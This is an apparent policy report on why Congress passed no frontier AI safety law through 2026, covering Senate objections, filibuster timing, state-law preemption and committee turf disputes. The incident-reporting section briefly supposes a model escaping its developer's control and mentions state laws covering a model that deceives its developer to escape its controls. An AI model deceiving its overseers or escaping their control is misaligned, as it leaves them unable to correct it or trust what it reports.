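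The same day, Mark Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass his own bill, which he called "pared down as possible." The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards, and would require frontier developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Cruz, whose own bill text was not yet public, objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he thought Warner's bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges." He also wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and he warned against legislating hastily or "in a closed manner."

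Lau and colleagues counted two AI safety bills that Republican senators blocked that month. Rand Paul blocked John Kennedy's, and the other was almost certainly Warner's, rather than the Hawley-Blumenthal bill or Bernie Sanders's ban. Including Warner's bill brings the number of proposals made by the end of September from 14 to 15, none of which had received a recorded floor vote.

### After the November election

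Democrats won both chambers in November. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to set up guardrails quickly once they took over. In a letter released on November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, complained that the Senate was acting too slowly on AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He asked the candidates for majority leader to have a plan ready on their first day and suggested a select committee.

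Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Schumer for the leadership, responded with an AI plan. He promised to move bipartisan AI bills through the Senate and set up a joint committee, and he backed mandatory independent evaluation of the leading companies (Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). He seems to have lost. O'Rourke (2026), a former Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote on December 3 that most of the incoming caucus had chosen Schumer, who in his view had not treated AI urgently enough.

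In early December there was still no sign of the lame-duck deal Cruz had mentioned. The incentives were the same as in December 2024, with the parties reversed. Democrats could expect better terms in January, when they would run the committees, so they had less reason to accept Cruz's terms before then. Although lame-duck sessions are often good for passing bills that both parties have already agreed on, they are a poor time to reach a new agreement if one party is about to gain power.

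Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the next Senate. If they win 56 seats, the possible total given in Hickenlooper's letter, a bill backed by every Democrat would need four Republican votes, down from 13 in the outgoing Senate. Getting four is realistic, but President Trump opposes regulation, and overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and two-thirds of the House.

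### Did the parties want different things?

*Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found that Democrats generally preferred heavier regulation than Republicans, but that members of both parties were "all over the map." The main bills of the 119th Congress had sponsors from both parties. Hawley, one of the most conservative senators, wrote his bill on compulsory testing with Blumenthal, a liberal. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan worked together on the FRONTIER Act, as did Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran on their kill switch bill.

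The disagreements within each party were about as wide as those between the parties. Among Republicans, Speaker Mike Johnson thought AI companies could "self-police," while Hawley wanted the government to test their models before release. Thom Tillis of North Carolina was between them. He rejected Trump's description of AI danger as a hoax, but wanted industry to draft its own rules, some of which Congress could then write into law. Democrats differed mostly over what to give up in exchange for a federal law. In June, a House Democratic commission refused to support the Obernolte-Trahan draft, but in September Hakeem Jeffries, the party's House leader, cited Trahan's work as an example of what Democrats were doing on AI.

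Party division does not appear to have been decisive. If it had been, the minority party should have done most of the blocking in the Senate, and bipartisan bills should have got clearly further than the rest. Both recorded objections in 2026 came from the majority party, and Paul's was against a fellow Republican. Cruz's objection to Warner, a Democrat, fits the party explanation better, although Cruz's complaints were about who would hold the power and what would happen to state laws. Bipartisan bills did no better than others in the 119th Congress. They did better in 2024, when the Commerce Committee approved two of them, but those two stalled at the floor, as all the other bills did.

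It is much harder to say whether 60 votes existed. By the end of September 2026, five sitting Republican senators had sponsored or were negotiating binding duties on frontier developers: Hawley, Kennedy, Thune, Cruz and Jerry Moran, who had joined Mitt Romney's bill in 2024. Adding all 47 members of the Democratic caucus brings the total to 52. This almost certainly understates the support for a bill that Thune brought to the floor, because many Republicans would follow their leader and few senators sponsor everything they would vote for. It overstates the support for any other bill, because the five wanted different things. For instance, Kennedy wanted a shutdown mechanism that companies would control, while Hawley wanted government testing.

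Warner told the Senate that he had not met a member of either party who didn't think "we need to move." If he was even roughly right, the 60th senator probably preferred some duty to none. But to write a bill they could vote on, senators had to choose a tester, a regulator and a rule on state laws all at once, and they never settled on a combination.

### Bills that leaders never brought up

No frontier AI bill has failed a cloture vote. That alone is little evidence of whether the 60-vote threshold mattered, because Senate leaders seldom schedule votes they expect to lose. The filibuster can therefore stop a bill without anyone having to use it.

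The 60-vote rule probably slowed the Senate bill in 2026 before it even reached committee. Cruz chaired a committee with a Republican majority, so he could have marked up a Republican bill and sent it to the floor on a party-line vote. Instead, he treated Democratic agreement as a condition of holding a markup. He would have had much less reason to wait if the bill had needed only a simple majority at each stage.

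The 60-vote rule did not stop frontier AI bills in the House, which has no filibuster. Republicans could have passed a bill there by a simple majority, with or without Democrats, but Johnson declined to bring one up before the election. The prospect of Senate inaction doesn't explain his decision either, since House leaders often hold votes on bills the Senate will ignore, and most bills that pass one chamber die in the other. Johnson didn't give the Senate as his reason. He said that regulation was unnecessary and would make the country lose its lead over China.

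Major bills can pass the Senate despite the 60-vote rule. Solender points to the Congress of 2021 and 2022, which had a 50-50 Senate but passed the first major gun safety law in decades, along with a $1.2 trillion infrastructure package and $280 billion for chipmaking and research. Members of both parties voted for each, and the leaders wanted them to pass.

### How much floor time was available

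Senators often said in September 2026 that they had run out of time. If opponents use every hour the rules allow and the Senate sits for eight hours a day, we estimate that passing a bill takes 11 days. On day 1 the leader files a cloture motion on whether to take up the bill, and the Senate votes on it on day 3. The 30 hours of consideration that follow run out on day 6. The leader then files a second cloture motion, on the bill itself. The Senate votes on that motion on day 8 and on the bill on day 11.

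The Senate usually meets on more than 150 days a year, so even this worst case would take up only about 7 percent of the days it meets in a year. It can also do other business while a cloture motion is pending. If the opponents are few and want to go home, they usually give up most of their debate time, and the process takes a few days. If nobody objects, the bill passes in minutes. How long a bill takes depends mostly on how many senators oppose it and how strongly, so when senators say they have no time for a bill, the reason is often that they disagree about it.

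Congress sometimes did lack the time to pass a bill. If the Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar bill had appeared on September 14, as seemed possible, the Senate would have had about 12 working days before it left to campaign, assuming its usual Monday-to-Thursday week. A contested bill could have taken 11 of them, even if the committee had skipped its markup. The House was about to leave for six weeks, so it could not have passed the bill before the election. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) concluded at the end of the month that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a weak one on electricity costs. The Romney group had even less time in December 2024.

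Other bills had plenty of time. The two that cleared the Commerce Committee in July 2024 had five months left, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill had been available for a year when its sponsors wrote to ask for a vote. Schumer could have found 11 days for the first two bills, and Thune could have done the same for the third, but both used the time for other business.

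## The dispute over overriding state AI laws

Members of Congress who wanted a frontier AI safety law also had to decide what to do about laws that states had already passed. From 2025, this question came up in most of the federal talks. AI companies and most Republican leaders wanted preemption, a federal override of state laws. Safety groups and most Democrats wanted binding standards for developers. The obvious bargain was to pass both together, but each side thought the other was asking too much and refused the concession the other needed.

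### The state laws at stake

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. It requires large developers to publish a plan for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives the statutory threshold for catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, in December 2025. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which adds independent audits. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

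None of the state laws is very strict. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS compared state bills with foreign rules and company policies, and found that the most demanding bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives the example of Elon Musk's company xAI, which complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework in general terms. The state has no realistic way to make the company write a better one.

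Companies could probably tolerate these state laws. They had more reason to worry about what the 50 state legislatures might pass next, and safety groups wanted to protect the states' freedom to pass further laws.

### The ten-year moratorium

Republicans first sought preemption without offering anything in return. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Bullock says it would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing." The moratorium covered far more than frontier AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), it applied to laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but spared laws that made AI easier to use.

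Backers of the moratorium on state AI laws chose the budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, under a procedure called reconciliation that prevents a filibuster. The moratorium therefore needed no Democratic votes but nearly every Republican one. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to remove it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a five-year version with Senator Ted Cruz and abandoned it a day later. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the bill, with Senator Thom Tillis casting the only vote to keep it.

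That tally exaggerates the opposition. Removing the provision took a simple majority, so if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus wanted it gone, four Republicans were enough. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the moratorium's backers could see they would lose, and even Cruz, its main advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it. The vote is good evidence that a Republican Senate would not pass preemption alone, but it is little help in judging whether senators would accept preemption in exchange for strong safety duties, because nobody had offered them that trade.

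### The defense bill and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 to override state AI laws, by adding preemption to the annual defense bill. That bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats could block preemption and had no reason to allow it without getting something in return. The leaders dropped the measure in early December. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes John Thune calling it "controversial" and both sides "kind of dug in." The article adds that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group focused on AI safety, backed state laws because it expected them to pass much faster than federal rules.

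On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. A president can't override state law by order, so he used indirect pressure. He told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous, and states with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. Finally, he asked his advisers to write a legislative recommendation for Congress.

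The order might have helped Republicans in the negotiations. If courts were going to strike down the state laws anyway, the laws' defenders would lose less by trading them away. But the threat did not stop New York's governor from signing the RAISE Act later that month, or Illinois from enacting its law the next year.

In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and set a minimally burdensome national standard, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child protection, their zoning powers over AI infrastructure, and control over their own use of AI. They would lose the power to regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign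 policy and national security.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both regulate AI development, so they would have been among the first state laws overridden. A minimally burdensome federal standard offered Democrats little in return.

### Three years of preemption for a federal framework

Jay Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill before Lori Trahan agreed. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, moved her to support it. Their June draft of the Great American AI Act was one of the first bipartisan attempts to combine federal duties on developers with preemption of state laws. As Bullock describes it, Obernolte accepted serious duties and Trahan accepted broad preemption.

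In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the two sponsors credited California, New York and Illinois with "serious work" but argued that AI's risks cross state lines. They also thought that only a law written by both parties would survive a change of Congress or president.

The draft's three-year ban applied to state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, and people disagreed about how many laws it covered. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three states' frontier laws, though Roll Call pointed out that the text did not distinguish this from preempting them. Her office also expected the draft to override a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking.

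Bullock expected courts to go further, because judges often consider a state law's effects as well as what it claims to regulate. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, a state chatbot law might count as regulating development if a company could obey it only by retraining its model. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override parts of a Texas law, including its ban on developing AI with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material.

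Opposition came quickly. The House Democrats' AI commission, led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not be the basis for productive talks. The AFL-CIO, the country's main federation of labor unions, opposed the preemption, as did the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and ARI, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Lieu said he shared Trahan's sense of urgency, but that a bill needs consensus among members and outside groups. The commission was writing its own plan for a Democratic majority in 2027, which gave it less reason to settle for this draft.

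ARI had run advertisements in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts before the draft was released. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would set a ceiling on state AI rules instead of a floor. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, argued that a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts state laws, and that this one did not.

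The draft did not win over Republican leaders either. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, supported preemption but said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte. Industry groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Bullock thought some critics were unfair to say the draft did not meet the moment, and he considered its federal framework the best anyone had proposed. But he judged the draft worse than no law because it overrode so much state law. He proposed "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress overrides state laws only on the subjects the federal law itself regulates. He predicted that with this change, most of the AI safety community would support the bill or stop opposing it.

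### A narrower version

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan tested a similar prediction with their FRONTIER Act, which would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. States would keep their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchases of AI.

The change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the June draft because of its preemption clause. The group endorsed the new bill, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

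Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was less satisfied. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson welcomed the revisions but pointed out that the bill would override the state laws at once, while the federal system of outside auditors would take years to set up. The sponsors had narrowed the preemption but removed its three-year limit, which would make it permanent. Carson also worried that loose drafting might extend it to state laws protecting patients and consumers.

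*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, also notes that nothing in the text made the preemption depend on the federal duties. If a company persuaded a court to strike down the bill's transparency requirements, states still could not enforce their own. The commentary suggests that adding one sentence would fix this.

Narrowing the preemption brought in some support, but the bill did not advance. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after July 23, when the House referred the bill to two committees.

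### The demand for a federal floor

Many of the opponents wanted a federal floor, a national minimum that states could exceed. On September 16, 2026, 20 organizations asked Senate leaders for one in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They wanted mandatory standards set by the government, not by companies, and compulsory independent evaluations. They warned Congress not to eliminate "strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards."

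The signatories extended beyond the AI safety movement. They included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, as well as Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. Public Knowledge also signed, although it had already endorsed the FRONTIER Act. It seems to have preferred a federal minimum that states could exceed, but to have been willing to accept narrow preemption if the federal duties were strong enough. A successful bargain would have needed many more groups willing to make the same compromise.

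On the same day, ten House members urged their leaders to act on AI immediately. The signers included Obernolte and Trahan, as well as Lieu and Foushee, whose commission had rejected the June draft. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes the signers as saying that some bipartisan bills were ready for committees to consider. Members on opposite sides of the preemption dispute evidently agreed that the House was moving too slowly, but this did not settle which bill it should pass.

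Two weeks after the November election, three House members published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would set minimum federal standards and let states go further. It would require developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their models, and it would give the government emergency power to stop a dangerous model. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Her Republican co-author, Celeste Maloy, said it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own."

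Maloy's position reflects a division among Republicans over preemption. Conservatives have traditionally defended the authority of states, and Republican governors helped defeat the moratorium on those grounds. The election also changed the bargaining, because Democrats will control the committees and the floor from January. They will no longer need to offer preemption to get a bill scheduled, but they will still need some Republican votes to pass it.

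### One duty under three sets of rules

Incident reporting shows what the two sides were arguing about. Suppose all three state laws are in force when a large developer loses control of a model for a few hours and somebody is hurt. The developer discovers this at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, after the danger has passed.

California gives developers 15 days to report, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Great American AI Act draft also allowed 15 days, but only 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The table compares three cases: full preemption, as in that draft; a federal floor with the same 15-day rule; and no federal law.

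| | Full preemption | Federal floor | No federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due by Thursday, March 4 | Nothing | Reports to New York and Illinois | Reports to New York and Illinois |
| Due by Tuesday, March 16 | Report to CAISI | Reports to CAISI and California | Report to California |
| Governments to notify | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| If a state later demands a report within 24 hours | No effect while the preemption lasts | The developer must comply | The developer must comply |

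Full preemption would give the company 12 extra days and leave it with one government to notify. The floor would add a fourth government. The practical difference is fairly small, since the company could write one report by Thursday and send it to all four, but the floor would still mean slightly more work than having no federal law.

On this duty alone, a company would most want full preemption and a safety group that wants early warnings would most want the floor, but each would rather have no federal law than the other's choice. If both have enough allies in Congress to block a bill, the result is no law, which is each side's second choice.

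Other differences make the ranking less clear. The state laws generally require developers to report an incident only if it caused actual harm. The draft had no such condition, so it would have required reports of some near misses that the state laws don't cover. But the state laws cover a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, which the draft left out. The draft's fines were up to $1 million per violation per day, while New York and Illinois can impose up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the federal penalties might have been weaker overall.

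A stricter federal rule could have benefited both safety groups and companies. If Congress had set a 72-hour deadline nationwide and overridden the state deadlines, safety groups would have kept the fastest warning then available, and the federal government would have received it too. Companies would have filed one report instead of three. Both sides might have preferred this to no law, so one-to-one preemption looked promising. But safety groups would also have given up any faster deadline a state might adopt later, and the value of that was much harder to estimate.

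### The case for each side

Supporters of preemption reasonably object to differing state rules. A company trains a model once and releases it across the country, so the strictest large state can end up setting policy for people who never voted for its legislators. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it overrides state laws, and calls a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating." The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act made a similar argument in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), where Scott Peters, a California Democrat, warned of a "fifty-state patchwork."

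This cost was still small for frontier safety laws in 2026. The three states that had such laws used very similar texts, and most duties fell on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The complaint was stronger against state AI laws in general, which also affect much smaller companies, but a frontier bill with narrow preemption would leave most of those laws in place.

There was also a safety argument for accepting a flawed federal law that preempted some state laws. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them, and the AI companies choose and pay the auditors. Bullock expects the auditors to compete by making as little trouble for the companies as possible. Under the June draft, CAISI would have licensed auditors, written rules on conflicts of interest and received $100 million a year. If advanced AI soon requires much stricter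 regulation, the federal government will have to do most of it, and it can't build the necessary expertise in a few months.

They also had good reason to fear that a weak federal law would replace working state laws. Most of the federal duties would have little effect until the Commerce Department wrote the rules, and Bullock doubted that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, would make writing them a priority. States had found it far easier than Congress to pass AI laws. A compromise written for the models of 2026 might therefore stay unchanged for years while models became more dangerous, because Congress would be unable to update it and states would be barred from acting themselves.

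That concern was mostly about future state laws, and so was the companies' complaint about a patchwork. The two sides were trying to agree on what safety groups should get in return for giving up laws that nobody had written. A safety group that expected states to pass much stronger laws by 2029 would demand a great deal. A company with the same expectation would concede more to get preemption, but would not necessarily accept duties that were just as strong.

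### Bills that set the dispute aside

No state had a frontier AI safety law before September 2025, so this dispute can hardly explain why the 2024 bills stalled. It better explains what happened in 2026, when Cruz objected to Mark Warner's bill partly over the patchwork of state laws and Maria Cantwell opposed replacing those laws with a weak federal standard. Because a senior member of each party held these positions, a bill could lose support whether or not it overrode state laws.

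But in the talks among Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the main disagreement was over who would test the models, not over preemption. The draft that Stan described would already have overridden state laws, so Klobuchar was at least willing to negotiate over preemption.

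## Rivalry between committees

Congress divides its work among committees by subject, and AI touches nearly every subject. By October 2025, almost every committee was holding hearings or introducing bills on AI, according to the *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025) by BGR Group, a lobbying firm. One theory of why nothing passed is that committee chairs would rather let a bill die than let another committee write it. Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, cites a New York Times report from late November that turf battles were slowing bipartisan efforts. Faisal goes further, arguing that these fights, not disagreements over policy, were blocking the first frontier AI law.

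If that is right, a bill that only one committee could claim should have advanced much more easily than a bill that two committees could claim.

### How a bill reaches its committee

In the Senate, sharing a bill between committees usually takes unanimous consent, so the chair who receives it rarely has to consult a rival.

When a House bill goes to several committees, the Speaker can set a deadline for the additional ones, usually after the primary committee has finished, and a committee that misses the deadline can no longer hold up the bill. Often the chairs instead exchange letters in which one agrees that their committee will skip its markup, and the other acknowledges that this doesn't weaken that committee's future claim to the subject. A second referral therefore needn't delay a bill for long if House leaders want it to pass.

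Sponsors can influence which committees receive a bill by choosing its regulator, because the committees that oversee a department have a claim to bills that give it new powers. The table shows which committees oversee the three departments that sponsors of frontier AI bills chose.

| Department | A frontier AI bill that would use it | Senate committees overseeing it | House committees overseeing it |
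|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | FRONTIER Act | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Energy and Commerce (rules for companies); Science (NIST, which houses CAISI) |
| Energy | AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy and Natural Resources; Armed Services (nuclear weapons) | Energy and Commerce; Science (civilian laboratories); Armed Services (nuclear weapons) |
| Homeland Security | AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Homeland Security |

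The department a bill would put in charge doesn't determine which committee handles the bill, though. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would put compulsory testing in the Energy Department, but the text of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) records a referral to the Commerce Committee. This is probably because the bill is mainly about what companies must do before they sell a product. The Romney group's 2024 bill would have put a review office in the Commerce Department, but *AI Primer for Congress Congressional Committees* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, lists it under the Senate Homeland Security committee, where Romney had a seat.

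The referral to the Commerce Committee hurt Hawley and Blumenthal, who had built their case in a Judiciary subcommittee and did not sit on Commerce. Ted Cruz, who chaired Commerce, had very different plans for AI. Nineteen days before they introduced their bill, he published a "light-touch" framework (Roll Call, *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework*, 2025) and a bill that would let AI companies request two-year waivers from federal regulations.

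In March 2026 Marsha Blackburn, who chairs one of the committee's subcommittees, cosponsored the bill. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) said she might have enough influence to get the committee to consider it, but warned that industry opposition could still stop it. Six months later the bill had not received a vote. No other committee was competing for it, and its two original sponsors needed only the agreement of the committee's chair, who wanted lighter regulation than they did.

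### Overlapping claims

In the Senate, the Commerce Committee has by far the strongest claim to jurisdiction over frontier AI. It handled both bills that advanced in July 2024, and it received the new version of the Future of AI Innovation Act that Todd Young and Maria Cantwell introduced in February 2026 (U.S. Senate, *S. 3952*, 2026).

Other Senate committees have claims to parts of the subject. Judiciary covers the courts and has a subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, which Blackburn also chairs, according to Future of Life Institute's *The Staffer’s Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026). Homeland Security, under Rand Paul, oversees the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency. American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* lists the labor committee as the committee for Mark Warner's Workforce Transparency Act.

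The House divides authority over AI more awkwardly. Energy and Commerce, under Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, has authority over most rules for companies that sell across state lines. Science, under Brian Babin of Texas, oversees research and NIST. Judiciary has a subcommittee with "Artificial Intelligence" in its name, though that subcommittee mainly handles courts and intellectual property.

This split makes voluntary measures easier to get through committee than binding ones. A bill that asks NIST to write guidelines can go through Science alone, but if it requires companies to follow them, Energy and Commerce has a strong claim to it too. A House member who wanted a committee vote therefore had some reason to leave binding duties out. In 2024 Science approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have imposed no duties on developers. In June 2026 it approved ten more AI bills.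 The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* lists them, including bills on research computing, education, workforce training and the reporting of AI flaws.

### Scalise, Guthrie and the Obernolte draft

The best evidence of rivalry in the House concerns the Great American AI Act, the draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4, 2026. The day before, Speaker Mike Johnson said he was "very optimistic" about the framework Obernolte was leading, according to Bloomberg Law's *Johnson Expects National AI Framework to Be Released Thursday* (2026). Less than a week later, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told reporters that he planned to look to Energy and Commerce and its chair, Guthrie, for AI legislation, rather than to Obernolte. This was a serious setback for the draft because Scalise helps decide which bills reach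 the floor.

Rank explains Scalise's statement at least as well as committee rivalry does. He was backing a committee chair over an ordinary member of the same committee. Obernolte and Trahan both sit on Energy and Commerce, and IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, from an association of privacy professionals, notes that both were prominent members of its commerce subcommittee but that neither had a leadership role. The episode looks like a contest between two committees because Obernolte also chairs the Science Committee's research and technology subcommittee.

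The draft was also too broad for one committee. Besides its rules for frontier developers, it gave Homeland Security a role in helping organizations deal with AI threats, directed the National Science Foundation to support AI education, and set up a hub for research on AI and jobs. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) counted four "pillars" in the draft. If the sponsors had introduced all of it, the Speaker would probably have had to refer it to at least four committees: Energy and Commerce, Science, Homeland Security, and Education and Workforce.

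Introducing the frontier provisions separately, as the FRONTIER Act, left out other committees' subjects and so reduced the number of committees involved. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went first to Energy and Commerce and "in addition" to Science, with no deadline yet for Science to finish. The bill still did not get a markup.

Guthrie did not reject the proposal. On July 1 he called it a possible starting point and said "don't count out" a regulatory framework that year (Whitford, 2026, *US Rep. Guthrie says 'don't count out' AI regulatory framework this year*). By September 16 he would not commit to a date for a committee vote and said it might not come until the next year. "I'm not saying nothing will happen," he said, but he thought a bill of that magnitude needed more (Mark, 2026, *No AI regulation until next year*). These remarks are considerably weaker than Faisal's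 account, in which Guthrie said the FRONTIER Act would no longer advance.

Guthrie's remarks also make it very unlikely that the FRONTIER Act was among the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved by then. The Science Committee's ten bills from June and its standards bill from July already add up to 11.

### Did rivalry stop a bill?

No frontier AI bill is known to have failed because two committees claimed jurisdiction over it. The FRONTIER Act is the closest case, but the committee holding it up was the primary one, and the Science Committee had little reason to resist a bill by one of its own subcommittee chairs. Guthrie may have wanted his committee to write its own version, doubted the policy, or been waiting for the White House. Chairs can press their claims in private, so there may have been a dispute that never became public.

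House leaders had shown that they could coordinate. In March 2026 Johnson, Scalise and the chairs of Energy and Commerce, Judiciary and Science jointly promised to act on the Trump administration's AI framework, in a statement published by the House Judiciary Committee, *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026). Agreeing on a statement is much easier than dividing up a bill, but Johnson, as Speaker, could impose deadlines if the chairs couldn't agree. He didn't need to, because no committee had finished with the FRONTIER Act.

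The evidence is even weaker in the Senate. A single committee approved both bills in July 2024, so rivalry did not prevent a markup, yet neither bill got a floor vote.

Cruz, who blocked Warner's frontier bill in September 2026, and Paul, who blocked John Kennedy's that month, both chaired committees, but their stated objections were mostly about policy, not about which committee should handle the bills. Cruz probably did care about his committee's role, because Warner's bill would have created a board in the Commerce Department, which the committee oversees, and passing it by unanimous consent would have bypassed the committee.

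The disagreement within the Senate Commerce Committee between Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, mattered more than rivalry between committees. Moving AI to a different committee would help only if that committee's leaders agreed more than Cruz and Cantwell did.

### Proposals for a new committee

Several Democrats wanted to bypass the existing committees. In September 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked the Senate's party leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer, to set up a select committee on AI at the start of the next Congress. A select committee is one that a chamber creates for a particular subject or inquiry. His office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee* says that both parties should share the committee's leadership, and that it should have subpoena power and produce "actionable legislative recommendations". According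 to Faisal, Gallego also filed a resolution that would let the committee subpoena executives and obtain records of their communications and finances.

Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico similarly called for a Senate select committee on AI on September 29. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith (2026)) described the committee's purpose as coordinating AI policy. John Hickenlooper's letter of November 19 asked for a committee with "power and resources" that would "complement the work of our other relevant committees", but did not specify the powers (Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026)). Both senators already sat on the Commerce Committee, so they were not just seeking a role in AI policy.

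Gallego proposed an explicitly bipartisan committee, while Hickenlooper argued that his proposed committee would help position Democrats as the party Americans trust on AI. Republicans would have little reason to support a committee meant to help Democrats, and they could filibuster a resolution to create it.

Chris Van Hollen proposed a joint committee, with members from both chambers. He complained that "the Senate moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI. A joint committee could help the chambers settle differences early, but both would have to agree to create it, and it would take territory from twice as many existing chairs as a committee in one chamber would.

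Cruz's alternative would leave the committees as they are and take no authority from his own, Commerce. He and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, introduced a bill to create a commission on the ethics of AI that would inform Congress and the public, according to News From The States. The Senate sent the bill to Commerce.

### What earlier committees could do

Whether a new committee would speed up legislation depends mostly on whether it could send bills to the floor, which many select committees cannot do. In 2007 House Speaker Nancy Pelosi created a select committee on energy independence and global warming that could hold hearings but not send bills to the floor. John Dingell, the Democrat who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, ridiculed the idea and kept control of climate bills. House Democrats replaced him with Henry Waxman in November 2008, and the House passed a major climate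 bill the following June. The change of chair did far more for that bill than the select committee had, though the Senate never voted on the bill.

A select committee without that power can still help pass a law if the standing committee cooperates. The leaders of the House select committee on China introduced a bill in March 2024 to force the sale of TikTok. Energy and Commerce approved it unanimously two days later, and it became law in April. A select committee on AI could draft a bill and build support for it, but a standing committee chair such as Guthrie would still decide whether to take it up.

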